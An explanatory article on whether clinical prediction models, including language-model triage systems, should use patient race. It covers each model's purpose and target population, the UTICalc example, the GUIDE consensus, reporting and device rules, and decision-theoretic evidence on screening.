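# Whether a health AI model should use race: the role of its purpose and target population

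## What it means for a health model to use race, and why purpose and population come first

A clinical prediction model is a formula or AI system that uses facts about a patient to estimate the chance of a health outcome. Doctors consult these models when deciding whom to test, treat, refer or operate on. Some models include the patient's recorded race among those facts. Since 2020, many American medical societies have removed race from their models, while other developers have kept it or built it into new ones. Researchers still disagree about which choice is better for patients. Much of that disagreement concerns two questions to settle before modelling starts, the model's purpose and its target population. The purpose covers the decision the model should inform, who makes that decision, and the outcome and action it concerns. The target population is the patients on whom clinicians will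 use the model, who may differ from the patients whose data trained it.

### One small model, with race and without

Clinical prediction models range from formulas with a handful of inputs to machine-learning systems with hundreds. In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) study UTICalc, a model with few inputs. It estimates the chance that a feverish child between 2 and 23 months old has a urinary tract infection. About 7% of feverish children under two in emergency departments have one. Children this young cannot give a urine sample on request, so a clinician has to collect it with a catheter, which is uncomfortable. UTICalc helps clinicians decide whether the chance of infection justifies using the catheter.

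The 2018 version used five yes-or-no facts: whether the child was under 12 months old, was a girl or an uncircumcised boy, had a temperature above 39°C, had no other source of fever, and was Black. The model added the weights of the facts that applied to a baseline, then converted the sum *s* into a probability, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)). This method is called logistic regression, and the weights are the numbers that best fit the records of past patients. The calculator recommended the catheter if *p* was 2% or more. This was its decision threshold, the predicted risk at or above which someone takes an action. At this threshold, the model correctly flagged about 95% of children with infections but correctly ruled out infection in only about 35% of those without one. The developers wanted a screening test that missed very few infections, which meant many children would get needless catheters.

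*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) reports that the model gave a child not described as Black roughly 2.5 times the risk of a Black child. If a nonblack child's estimated risk is 3%, a Black child with the same other answers gets about 1.2%, and only the nonblack child is recommended a catheter. At that ratio, race changes the recommendation only when the nonblack estimate is between 2% and 5%.

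A model that takes recorded race as an input, as this one did, is race-aware. A model that does not is race-unaware. UTICalc became race-unaware in 2022, when its developers dropped race and added two other facts, a previous urinary infection and a fever of 48 hours or longer. Its overall accuracy hardly moved, but the advice to individual children did. Among 112 Black children, Anderson and colleagues found, the new version recommended a catheter for 27 whom the old one would have spared, and spared 7 whom the old one would have tested. Among 180 nonblack children the figures were 8 and 35. So about a quarter of the recommendations flipped while the total number of catheters stayed about the same. Some of that is due to the two new inputs and not to race. The new version also came closer to catching infections at the same rate in both groups, yet the estimated value of the resulting care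 did not change detectably. (Anderson and colleagues valued outcomes by what an insurer or patient would pay, which is a thin measure of a child's discomfort.)

Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a well-calibrated model gives 1,000 children a 2% risk of infection, about 20 of them will turn out to have one. A model can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated within groups. For example, if two groups of equal size have true risks of 2% and 4%, a model that gives everyone a 3% risk is right on average but wrong for every individual. If the threshold for action were 3.5%, everyone in the higher-risk group would miss out on an action that their true risk calls for.

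### Input, check and subject

Even when a formula leaves out race, recorded race has two other uses. People can use it to check whether a model works equally well for different groups. It can also be the subject of research, as when researchers study how cancer risk factors and outcomes differ by race.

In practice, people often confuse using race as a model input with using it to check results. MDedge reports that clinicians at one health system struggled to see why their employer still broke down patient outcomes by race while telling them that race was being removed from their calculators. The breakdown is meant to reveal problems in the system and doesn't show how to score the next patient. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, from August 2026, compared emergency-department models trained with and without race, found that their predictions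 differed, and similarly suggested that race may be better suited to auditing a model for fairness than to making its predictions.

Auditing a race-unaware model for racial bias requires the race data that the model ignores. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* examines models that leave race out, and checking them for bias required knowing each patient's race. The supply of such data is a current concern because in July 2025 the US agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people, stopped collecting some race and ethnicity information, according to Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026).

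Records of race can also be unreliable. According to Were, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models*, race in American administrative databases is more likely to be wrong for non-White patients, and the share of missing entries can vary widely between groups. Reliability also depends on whether patients reported their own race or staff guessed it. Such errors make race less useful both as a model input and for auditing the model.

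A model can still use race indirectly when race is not one of its inputs. Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, point out that insurance status or a patient's pattern of other illnesses can stand in for race. A model trained on records of unequal care can also reproduce that inequality without any data on race.

### Why a social category still predicts

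Race sorts people by visible traits such as skin color and hair texture, and ethnicity by language, religion and shared heritage. Visweswaran, Sadhu and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *Online database of clinical algorithms with race and ethnicity*, but found that only three of the 48 calculators in a collection treated race and ethnicity as separate inputs. The collection used 49 different racial and ethnic labels. Many calculators had a category called "other," usually without a definition of who belonged in it. The categories also change over time. The US government recognized four races in 1977 and recognizes six now. Guidelines do not specify what a doctor should enter for a patient with a White mother and a Black father.

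People call race a social category partly because of genetic evidence. Genetic variation is greater within racial groups than between them, and race does not map onto discrete genetic types. A difference in outcomes by race is therefore not in itself evidence of a biological difference.

It can still be a real difference, and race can still help to predict it. Where race affects where people live, what they earn and how clinicians treat them, it can serve as a proxy, a variable that stands in for something the model does not measure. Sometimes race stands in for social circumstances. Were and colleagues cite a model of deaths in hospital whose predictions for Black patients improved once its developers added data such as location, income, wealth, language and education. Sometimes race stands in partly for ancestry. The index that rates donor kidneys long counted Black donors' kidneys as riskier,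 and some observers proposed replacing race in the index with a test for APOL1, a gene whose risk variants are associated with ancestry. Race can also stand in for the behavior of clinicians. Staff decide whom to admit to hospital, so a link between race and admission may reflect how they treat patients as well as how ill the patients are.

Often nobody knows why a patient's race changes a model's prediction. The American heart surgeons' risk calculator estimated a low-risk White patient's chance of dying in a bypass operation at 0.492%, and at 0.586% if the user changed the race to Black. Its developers acknowledged that they did not know what caused the difference.

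*Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, from June 2026, found that 35.9% of Black patients had a cardiovascular event within three years, against 20.7% of White patients, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Yet with the other predictors in the model, removing race would lower the estimate for a Black patient at average risk by only about 3 points. The measured factors therefore account for most of the gap, and the race term accounts for a remainder that the model does not explain. The researchers kept race anyway, because removing it would underestimate risk in the group with the most disease.

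### How removal became the default demand

Race correction, or adjusting a result for the patient's race, goes back to nineteenth-century lung measurements. It was still respectable in 2003, when a debate in the *New England Journal of Medicine* ended with the view that doctors would be unwise to stop recording race while so little was known about the genome.

Seventeen years later, Vyas and colleagues published a table of race-adjusted tools across medicine in the same journal. One, a heart failure score, added three points to the estimated risk of death for any patient who was not Black, and the American Heart Association gave no rationale. Since clinicians used the score to decide who got more care, the adjustment could steer care away from Black patients. The kidney equation made Black patients' kidneys look healthier, which could delay a referral. Vyas and colleagues argued that while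 the causes of such differences remain uncertain, medicine should favor practices that may narrow inequities over those that may widen them.

Their evidence was stronger on the direction of each adjustment than on its consequences. Most of the harms in the table are things a tool "may" or "could" do. A study they cite found that Black and Latinx patients with heart failure at a Boston hospital were less likely to reach the cardiology service, but it did not trace this to the score. The article was influential because it set the adjustments side by side, which made the lack of explanation easy to see, and because of its timing. Horsfall and colleagues attribute the wider shift to the unequal toll of COVID-19 and the murder of George Floyd in May 2020.

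Medical societies had developed or endorsed most of these tools, Cleveland Manchanda, Aikens and colleagues note in *Efforts in Organized Medicine to Eliminate Harmful Race-Based Clinical Algorithms* (2024), so a change in the societies' policies could spread quickly. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that kidney specialists recommended a race-free equation in 2021 and that the US transplant network required it from July 2022. Obstetricians revised their calculator for vaginal birth after a cesarean at about the same time, and the main American and European lung societies followed in 2023. In cardiology, the race-free PREVENT equations, which estimate the risk of heart disease and stroke, have been the norm only since March 2026, a doctor writes in Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026).

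According to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a growing number of specialties and institutions had moved away from race-based tools by November 2026. But of the 48 calculators that Visweswaran and colleagues had listed by March 2025, only seven had dropped race and ethnicity: those for kidney function, donor kidneys, lung function, cardiovascular risk, anemia in pregnancy, vaginal birth after cesarean, and UTICalc. The list leaves out AI software that US regulators treat as a medical device, because almost none of it comes with public information on whether race is an input. Outsiders therefore can't count how many of the newest and most complex models use race.

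Some heart-risk models outside the United States include ethnicity. Europe's SCORE2 multiplies its estimates by a factor for ethnicity, and Singapore's version of an older American score keeps ethnicity as an input, according to *Race and Ethnicity in Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction for Multiethnic Populations* (July 2026). In the United States, McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026) describes uneven adoption of the race-free kidney equation. In a coalition of hospitals that the Digital Medicine Society followed, every member that worked on the kidney equation made the switch, but five of the eight that worked on lung tests were still planning in 2024, delayed by the cost of new hardware and software.

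Official advice has become more cautious about removing race. A US government research agency reviewed the literature in 2024 and concluded that the benefits and risks depend heavily on the clinical context.

### Purpose and population in the life cycle of a model

One way to make "context" more specific is to divide it into the steps of a model's life cycle. Were and colleagues sort the questions about race into six steps: purpose, population, data, model development, model validation and deployment. Each step depends on the earlier ones, but a problem at a late step can also send a team back to an early one.

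At the purpose step, Were and colleagues separate two kinds of project. In the first, the team asks a question unrelated to race, such as which patients are likely to die within a year, but the model may perform differently across groups. In the second, the team studies racial differences directly. In both cases, the team must say what race represents in the model and not use it as a substitute for genetic variation. The team should also ask whether the model meets a pressing need of the groups it affects, what each group stands to gain or lose, and how to resolve conflicts between groups. Were and colleagues prefer to resolve these conflicts by consensus, and concede that systematic ways of ranking different groups' needs are lacking.

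Their list for this step omits what the user will do with the estimate, which matters a great deal for race. Horsfall and colleagues do raise it. If a patient and doctor will use the estimate to choose a course of action together, the main worry is that it may be less accurate for some groups. If an institution will use it to allocate something scarce, such as transplants, an accurate estimate can still produce an unfair distribution. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, argue that using race to move someone up or down the waiting list for a donor organ is ethically different from using it to help that person decide about a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol.

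Were and colleagues use "population" to mean chiefly the people whose data train and test the model, though they also count the people on whom clinicians will use it as stakeholders. They ask what each racial category means in the setting at hand, whether it means the same in other places and periods, and whether the people concerned have had a say. Categories can differ between countries: a study of 21,617 adults in Amsterdam separated African Surinamese from Ghanaian residents, two groups that an American form would probably combine. Mensah (2026) discusses the study in *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment* and writes that race-free heart and kidney equations have had little testing in diverse populations outside North America.

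Were and colleagues say that early checks can catch problems before they compound. A stronger reason to begin with these two steps is that the later ones depend on their answers. Development searches for the weights that best reproduce the chosen outcome, and validation compares the predictions with that same outcome. If the team chose the cost of care as the outcome when it meant the need for care, a better algorithm will predict cost more accurately and the validation results will look excellent. Validation can also miss a mistake in the choice of population. A test on held-back records from the training hospitals shows how the model performs for patients like theirs, and a group missing from the records is also missing from the test. UTICalc's developers could not have derived their 2% threshold for action from the children's records, because it depends on how bad a missed infection is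 compared with a needless catheter. A team that discovers a mistake in any of these choices during validation can still correct it, but only by choosing a different outcome, population or threshold, and then fitting and testing the model again.

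## What a statement of purpose has to specify

UTICalc's purpose is to help clinicians decide whether to collect a feverish child's urine with a catheter. They do so if the chance that the child currently has a urinary tract infection is 2% or more. Catheters are not in short supply, so testing one child does not prevent another from being tested.

A complete statement of purpose specifies the decision, who makes it, the action that follows, whether only a limited number of patients can receive that action, the outcome and its time span, and the threshold or ranking rule. A purpose such as "identify high-risk patients" specifies none of these, not even what the patients are at risk of.

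### Three ways to complete a vague purpose

Suppose a health system has 10,000 patients with prediabetes (blood sugar above normal but below the diabetic range) and wants to identify those at high risk of developing diabetes. The table shows three ways to complete this statement of purpose.

| | Advising a patient | Ranking for a limited program | Finding out why groups differ |
|---|---|---|---|
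| Decision | Whether to start a preventive drug | Who gets one of 500 places on a diet and exercise course | Which causes of a racial gap in diabetes to tackle |
| Who makes it | The patient, with a doctor | A program manager | Public health staff |
| Action | A prescription | An offer of a place | Funding for clinics or food programs |
| Outcome and time span | Diabetes within three years | Diabetes within three years | The gap in new cases over ten years |
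| Threshold or ranking rule | The risk at which this patient finds the drug worth its side effects | The 500 highest estimates | None |
| Is the action scarce? | No | Yes | The budget is limited, but nobody ranks patients |
| Question about race | Does race improve the estimate enough to change some patients' choices? | Who gets the places with race in the model, and who without it? | What produces the difference between the groups? |

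When a doctor advises a patient, a change in the risk estimate affects only that patient. If a race-unaware model puts a Black patient's risk at 8% when her true risk is 11%, she may turn down a drug she would have wanted. An overestimate can lead another patient to take a drug for little benefit.

When a model is used for ranking, however, each person moved into the top 500 by a race term displaces someone else, and the risk needed for a place depends on who else is on the list. A more accurate model helps the manager predict who is likely to become ill, but it doesn't determine who ought to have the places.

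A prediction model is the wrong tool for the public health staff, whether or not it uses race. The weight on race changes when a developer adds or drops another input, so the staff cannot use that weight to identify a cause.

### The GUIDE consensus

Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues, in *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)* (2024), give separate rules for advising and for ranking. They convened 14 experts from fields including medicine, statistics, computer science, law and ethics. The panel met five times by video between November 2020 and November 2021 and used a modified Delphi process, a structured way of reaching agreement. Members rated each proposed item anonymously, saw the ratings and comments, discussed and reworded the item, and voted again. Each of the 31 final items met the requirement of agreement from at least 75% of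 those voting. The panel also heard the views of two patient focus groups at its last meeting.

Much of GUIDE depends on a distinction between non-polar and polar uses. In a non-polar use, both overestimates and underestimates can harm the patient, so an accurate prediction is in the patient's interest. Ladin and colleagues give the example of a man considering a biopsy after a raised result on a prostate blood test. In a polar use, the patient benefits from a prediction in one direction, whether or not it is accurate. For example, someone waiting for a donor organ benefits from a score that moves them up the list. Most polar uses involve scarce resources, but some do not. A psychiatric patient facing involuntary commitment would prefer a low risk score regardless of how many beds the hospital has. A statement of purpose should therefore also specify whether patients have reason to want a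 particular prediction.

In non-polar uses, the panel would allow race as an input only if its predictive effect is statistically robust, independent of other facts that staff can obtain, and large enough to change the decision for some patients. In polar uses, the choice should depend mainly on whether including race would reduce disparities, and evaluators should check how the model would distribute the resource across racial groups.

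These rules are a compromise between two principles. Anticlassification is the principle that decisions should not use a person's race at all. Antisubordination is the principle that decisions should not worsen a disadvantaged group's position, even if avoiding this requires using race. The panel generally objected to using race in prediction models but made an exception where leaving it out would harm people of color.

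UTICalc, a calculator for urinary infection, shows how the non-polar rule might work. Its old race term could alter decisions, but it arguably failed the independence condition, because the developers replaced it with two facts that a parent can supply and lost hardly any overall accuracy. Ladin and colleagues object that not all the teams that removed race from calculators for urinary infection, vaginal birth after cesarean and kidney function had shown that the new versions were well calibrated within racial groups.

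The panel does not require developers to know why race predicts an outcome. Were and colleagues are stricter, and generally advise including race only when it can make a model fairer and its role in the data is clear. Ladin and colleagues reply, in effect, that prediction needs only an association that holds up in similar patients. The weight on a predictor in a valid model can even have the opposite sign from its true causal effect. They add that a patient's extra risk matters just as much for the decision when nobody can explain it. This seems right for a patient deciding about a biopsy, provided that the extra risk is real and not a result of how clinicians recorded the outcome. The panel tells developers to check for that problem, which a later section discusses.

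The panel's consensus is weaker evidence for the polar and non-polar distinction than the voting figures make it seem. The panel started from the framework in Paulus and Kent's 2020 paper, and both co-chaired the panel with Ladin. The panel also reasoned from American circumstances, and Ladin and colleagues doubt its conclusions would apply in the same way elsewhere.

They also admit that the line between the two uses is not always clear, and that a non-polar use can become polar when resources run short. For example, while COVID-19 antivirals were scarce, some American states promoted race-aware models to help decide who should get them first. If there were enough for everyone, the same estimate would just help a patient decide whether to take the drug. A shortage could therefore change the test for the race term from accuracy to the effect on disparities, even if the formula stayed the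 same. A purpose statement should record the assumed capacity and what will happen if demand exceeds it.

### What reporting and device rules require

Existing guidelines cover much of what a statement of purpose has to specify. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a 27-item checklist for researchers who publish a prediction model. Researchers should describe the target population, the model's purpose within the care pathway and its intended users. They should also define the outcome and its time horizon, explain why they chose that outcome, and justify any threshold. No item covers scarcity, so a team could write that its model guides enrollment in a program without saying how many places the program has.

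The checklist addresses race indirectly. Researchers should report known health inequalities, any steps they took to make the model fair, and its performance in key groups. They should also explain how they chose their predictors, but no item calls for a specific reason for including or omitting race. Collins and colleagues stress that their recommendations cover how to report a model, not how to build one.

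A hospital choosing a model can use *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for judging models and the studies behind them. The assessor first writes down the population, outcome, timing, setting and intended use, then works through 34 questions, 16 on how the developers built the model and 18 on how researchers tested it. The assessor also rates how well the model fits the hospital's intended use rather than the developer's, so a well-built model can still get a poor rating for a particular hospital.

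None of the 34 questions mentions race, though some could expose problems with using it as a predictor. One is whether researchers defined and assessed predictors in a similar way for all participants. If some patients reported their own race and clerks guessed it for others, the answer is no.

Medical-device regulators call the purpose statement an "intended purpose" or "intended use." In *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023), the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) says manufacturers should describe what the software does, what the user does with its output, and who the patients and users are, as well as the setting. MHRA lists vagueness among the four most common faults, and counts a purpose as vague if it doesn't explain how the output should influence a clinical decision. If the manufacturer doesn't define the patient population,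 the agency assumes the largest one possible, and the manufacturer needs evidence that the product is safe and effective for all of it.

The agency's worked example is software for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye. In the vague version, the software covers "patients with diabetes" and alerts users when to refer them for treatment. In the improved version, it helps trained optometrists identify stage 1 disease in adults aged 40 to 70 with type 2 diabetes. This version describes patients and users much more precisely but omits referral, so the reader no longer knows what should follow a positive result. Manufacturers must consider whether to divide the population by characteristics that affect safety or performance, but the guidance does not name race as one of them.

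A federal disclosure requirement in the United States is about to end. Since January 2025, developers of certified health-record software have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they offer, including its intended use and population, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in such software. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) reports that the government finalized a rule on October 26, 2026, that eliminates these "model cards." Most of the rule takes effect 60 days after its publication on October 28, and the rest on January 1, 2027. Hospitals can still ask vendors for the information, but certification will no longer guarantee that they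 get it.

### Language models without a fixed purpose

All these guidelines assume that somebody has chosen a purpose, but a general-purpose language model has no fixed clinical purpose. The same model can draft a referral letter, explain a blood test and suggest which patient a doctor should see first.

MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* summarizes a February 2026 discussion of this problem among regulators, companies, health service staff and patient representatives. The summary is not MHRA policy. A language model may have unvalidated abilities and can produce output that its manufacturer didn't intend. Participants thought that disclaimers such as "not a substitute for a doctor's advice" were not enough, and that a product's actual functions should determine whether it counts as a medical device. They also wanted technical limits to keep products within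 their purpose. However, patients who find a regulated product too restrictive can turn to a general-purpose model without such limits.

The developer of a formula decides whether race is an input. A language model receives whatever is in the patient's notes, which may include race, so often nobody has made that decision. People can check whether changing the racial descriptor changes the model's output.

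Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, ran this test on 120 real emergency-department cases. They prepared five versions of each case that differed only in the patient's stated race: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or not given. Five language models then assigned each version a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

Working alone, the models gave the Black and White versions of a patient different urgency levels in 6.2% to 10.6% of comparisons. Because the models' answers are partly random, some of these differences would probably appear even between identical texts. The direction of the differences is stronger evidence that race affected the ratings. When the levels differed, Llama rated the Black version more urgent 99 times and the White version 11 times. For Phi-4, the most balanced model, the counts were 63 and 26.

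Some developers now combine several copies of a model into a team, hoping that exchanging answers will average out errors. Wang and colleagues built teams of five copies, which exchanged answers over two rounds before a final step produced one decision. They tried four arrangements. In three of them, each copy received the answers of all the others, of two neighbors, or of only the previous copy in a chain. In the fourth, the copies communicated through a hub. In all 20 combinations of model and arrangement, the versions of the cases with Black patients received more urgent triage on average. The gaps were small, between 0.019 and 0.069 of a triage level, equivalent to moving 2 to 7 of every 100 Black patients up one level. The 20 results are not fully independent, because they all come from the same 120 cases.

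Wang and colleagues added a fairness instruction to the final step and, separately, removed racial words from its input. Neither change moved the gap by more than about 0.02 of a level, because the copies' earlier triage numbers already reflected the descriptor. Instructing every copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed the problem. When the researchers had two of the models explain their decisions, none of the 1,983 explanations behind differing decisions mentioned race.

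Giving each copy a different racial version of the patient worked better. When every copy also received all the others' answers, the gap between the copies given the Black and White versions shrank by 67% to 94%. A simpler fix is to remove the racial descriptor before any copy receives the case. The gap is then zero because the versions are identical, and accuracy stayed about the same. In real records, other details can still hint at a patient's race.

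Wang and colleagues consider the disparity harmful even though it gives Black patients higher priority. Emergency capacity is finite, unnecessary tests carry risks, and in their view care should depend on patients' needs, not their identity. Their test counts any response to race as a fault, which applies anticlassification to a model's output. A race-aware calculator such as the 2018 UTICalc fails such a test by design. Under GUIDE's rules, failing the test would not by itself rule out a triage model, because triage is a polar use when staff are short, and a reduction in disparities could justify using race. But that justification has to be made for a stated purpose, which a general-purpose model does not have.

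The experiment also can't show whether the more urgent level would have been right for Black patients, because the Black and White versions describe the same person. The models working alone matched the recorded triage level only 35% to 44% of the time on the 60 cases used to check accuracy, which makes them a poor basis for triaging patients of any race.

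## Predicting risk for one patient's own decision

The case for using race is strongest when a decision concerns one patient's health, as decisions about taking a statin, having a biopsy or getting a diabetes test usually do. Two health economics papers make this case most fully. Manski (2022), in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, argues that removing race from risk estimates would harm patients of all races. Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022), in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, extend the argument to a society in which racism has already made some groups sicker than others.

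### The argument for using every predictor

Manski's conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The care one patient receives does not affect any other patient.
2. The doctor chooses whatever is best for the patient, counting benefits and harms.
3. The doctor knows the true probability of the outcome among patients with the same recorded facts.
4. For some patients, adding race to those facts changes the probability enough to change the best choice.

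Let *x* stand for the facts a doctor always uses, such as age and weight, and *z* for race. A doctor who knows only *x* has to give the same care to everyone with the same *x*. A doctor who also knows *z* can choose separately for each race, and can still give everyone the same care if that is best. The extra fact therefore can't make the best available choice worse. If *u*(*a*) is a patient's well-being after action *a*, and E means the average over patients,

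max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*) | *x*] ≤ E[ max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*) | *x*, *z*] | *x* ].

The left side is the best average result possible when everyone with the same *x* gets the same choice. The right side is the average result when each race gets the choice that is best for it. The two sides are equal only if one choice is best for every race. The fourth premise rules that out for some patients, so the right side is larger for them.

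This falls slightly short of showing that removing race harms every race. Suppose the only options are to screen or not to screen. Among people with the same *x*, the pooled risk lies between the risks of the separate groups, so the race-unaware choice is right for at least one group. Removing race harms every race only if each race gets the wrong choice for some combination of age, weight and the other facts.

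Manski and colleagues then add an earlier period, in which unequal living conditions make some people sicker and prevention could reduce the damage. They conclude that prevention belongs in that period, but that a doctor seeing a patient should still use every fact that predicts the outcome. They accept that race is an imperfect measure of what affects health, and would drop it if it added no predictive power to measures of genes, deprivation or biological markers.

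Manski answers the objection that race is a social category by pointing to the use of family history in a breast cancer calculator. Relatives share both genes and surroundings, and people can use family history without knowing how much each contributes. He gives a similar answer to critics who want a causal explanation first, a dispute covered in a later section. He answers the objection that race-aware tools widen inequities by saying that a doctor who does the best for each patient treats nobody unfairly. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, adds that if a treatment works better in some groups than others, equal treatment rates will produce unequal health, so "equity" can't mean both equal treatment rates and equal health.

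His reply on inequity depends on the second premise. Briggs, whom Manski and colleagues quote, concedes that the best decision uses every variable associated with the outcome. But he doubts that medicine applies racial variables without bias, and says this makes race unlike the other inputs. Manski thinks critics have to explain why doctors may use other patient characteristics but not race, and to show that the social benefit of leaving race out exceeds the harm to care. The size of that harm is an empirical question.

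### What a better estimate is worth

*Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) estimates the harm for one decision, whether to screen a person for diabetes. The paper sets the cost of screening, including the test and time off work, at 1. The benefit of finding diabetes in someone who has it is *r*, in the same units. For a person whose risk is *p*, the expected net benefit of screening is therefore *pr* − 1. Screening is the better option if *p* is greater than 1/*r*, and at exactly 1/*r* neither option is better. The paper sets *r* at 70, which puts the threshold at about 1.4%, close to the 1.5% that guidelines imply.

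In a simple example, two groups of equal size have true risks of 1% and 2%. A race-unaware model predicts a 1.5% risk for everyone and recommends screening them all. In units of the cost of one screening, people in the first group lose 0.3 on average (70 × 0.01 − 1) and people in the second gain 0.4, for an overall average gain of 0.05. A race-aware model would recommend screening only the second group, for an average gain of 0.2 across both groups. If a screening costs $100, using race is worth $15 per person in this example.

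Coots and colleagues studied diabetes risk using data from about 18,000 participants aged 18 to 70 in a national health survey from 2011 to 2018. Their model without race used age and body mass index, a measure of weight for height. About 2% of Asian participants with a predicted risk of 1% had diabetes, while just under 1.5% of White participants with a predicted risk of 2% did. The model also underestimated risk for Black and Hispanic participants. Adding income, insurance, waist size, family history and several other factors did not fix the errors, but adding race and ethnicity largely did.

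| Group | Same screening decision with and without race | Average gain per person from using race, if a screening costs $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 84% | $7.70 |
| White | 93% | $1.60 |
| Hispanic | 96% | $0.05 |
| Black | 97% | $0.04 |

The average gain across the whole population was only about $1.50, for two reasons. Most people are far from the threshold, so a better estimate doesn't change their decision. For example, someone whose estimate rises from 10% to 20% should be screened either way. And people close enough to the threshold for their decision to change have little at stake, because the costs and benefits of screening nearly balance there. The Asian group's average gain works out to about $48 for each of the 16% whose decision changed, or half the cost of a screening. White participants gained by avoiding unnecessary tests.

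Leaving race out of this model therefore did almost no harm to Black and Hispanic participants, even though the model underestimated their risk. A gain of $1.50 per person would still total $150 million across 100 million adults. The calculation assumes that finding diabetes is worth the same to everyone, whatever their age or race.

Using race matters more when screening is scarce. If there were only enough money to screen the riskiest half of Americans, the threshold would rise to about 6%, although individuals would still benefit from screening at any risk above about 1.5%. A person at 6% risk would gain a net benefit of 3.2 times the cost of a screening (70 × 0.06 − 1), so being wrongly placed below the threshold would matter a great deal. Coots and colleagues estimate that using race would then benefit minority patients roughly ten times as much as it would without rationing. Rationing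 also raises questions of fairness, which the next section discusses.

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) later repeated the exercise in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, using established race-aware calculators for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. They estimated race-unaware risk by computing each person's risk under every race and averaging the results, weighted by how common each race was among people with the same other characteristics. The race-aware and race-unaware estimates led to the same decision for 98% of people for heart disease, 97% for breast cancer and 95% for lung cancer.

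This time the unit was the benefit of treating or screening one person who truly needs it. For heart disease, the race-unaware model provided 388 units per 10,000 people, and using race added 2.0. For breast cancer, using race added 0.49 to the race-unaware model's 11, and for lung cancer it added 1.76 to 158. No racial group gained more than 17 per 10,000 for any of the diseases. If statins were scarce and went only to people with a heart risk above 12%, the gain for Black patients would be about 80.

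Coots and colleagues assumed that the race-aware calculators were correct, so the race-unaware versions could not have performed better. The researchers could therefore estimate how much using race might help, but not test whether these calculators use it well. A race-unaware model built from scratch, with other inputs added, might also perform closer to the race-aware calculators than their averaged version did.

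These figures also assume that early action benefits Black and White women equally. Black American women get breast cancer less often than White women, but their death rate from it is 40% higher. If early action benefits them more, *r* is larger and their threshold should be lower. Race would then affect the decision through the threshold as well as the risk estimate, and knowing it could be worth more than estimated here.

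The same pattern appears in UTICalc, whose developers actually built a race-unaware version. Anderson and colleagues estimated the average value of care at 0.9504 under the old version and 0.9499 under the new one, despite the many changed recommendations.

### When the probabilities are only estimates

Manski's third premise is that the doctor knows the true probabilities. Real models estimate them from limited records, and an extra input can make the estimates worse.

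*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* tested this on 4,230 patients who had surgery for bowel cancer in one Californian health system. The cancer returned within three years in 13.8% of Black patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients, 12.5% of Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients and 9.5% of White patients. To help decide how closely to monitor each patient for the cancer's return, the researchers built one race-unaware model and three race-aware ones. They tested each model on patients whose records had not been used to fit it.

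The simplest race-aware model added race and let its effect vary with cancer stage. Calibration improved most for Black patients. The race-unaware model had overestimated risk for low-risk Black patients and underestimated it for high-risk ones. Its calibration slope in this group was 1.51, and adding race brought the slope down to 1.09, closer to the ideal of 1.

The results were less favorable when the researchers used the estimates to decide who should get closer monitoring, choosing anyone with an estimated risk of 5% or more. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the race-unaware model first, then the figure for the simplest race-aware one. The last column gives the benefit achieved as a share of the maximum possible.

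| Group | Recurrences missed | Patients without recurrence flagged | Share of possible benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% → 7.9% | 69.1% → 64.1% | 62.7% → 60.4% |
| Black | 8.3% → 7.0% | 65.0% → 74.9% | 72.5% → 70.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% → 9.2% | 70.0% → 75.7% | 65.2% → 66.2% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% → 1.6% | 64.4% → 81.9% | 65.7% → 67.5% |
| Everyone | 7.2% → 7.3% | 68.2% → 69.9% | 65.4% → 64.6% |

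With race included, the model missed fewer recurrences in every minority group, but many more patients in those groups would have had unnecessary monitoring. The gap between groups in the rate of these false alarms grew from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points. Black patients were slightly worse off overall. By a rough count, the race-aware model caught one more recurrence among the 554 Black patients and flagged about 47 more who had none. At a 5% threshold, catching one recurrence justifies only about 19 false alarms, so the harm outweighed the benefit. For Hispanic patients, monitoring everyone would have achieved 67.5% of the possible benefit, more than using any of the four models.

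These differences are small, and the researchers gave no margins of error for the benefit figures. They concluded that including race made the model fairer on several measures, which is true of calibration and missed recurrences. But for the decision the model was meant to inform, the evidence does not clearly favor including race or leaving it out.

The other two race-aware models were more elaborate. One let the effect of every input vary by race, and the other was fitted separately to each group. Both ranked patients less accurately than the race-unaware model in every group. The researchers attribute this to the small numbers; only about 76 of the Black patients had a recurrence.

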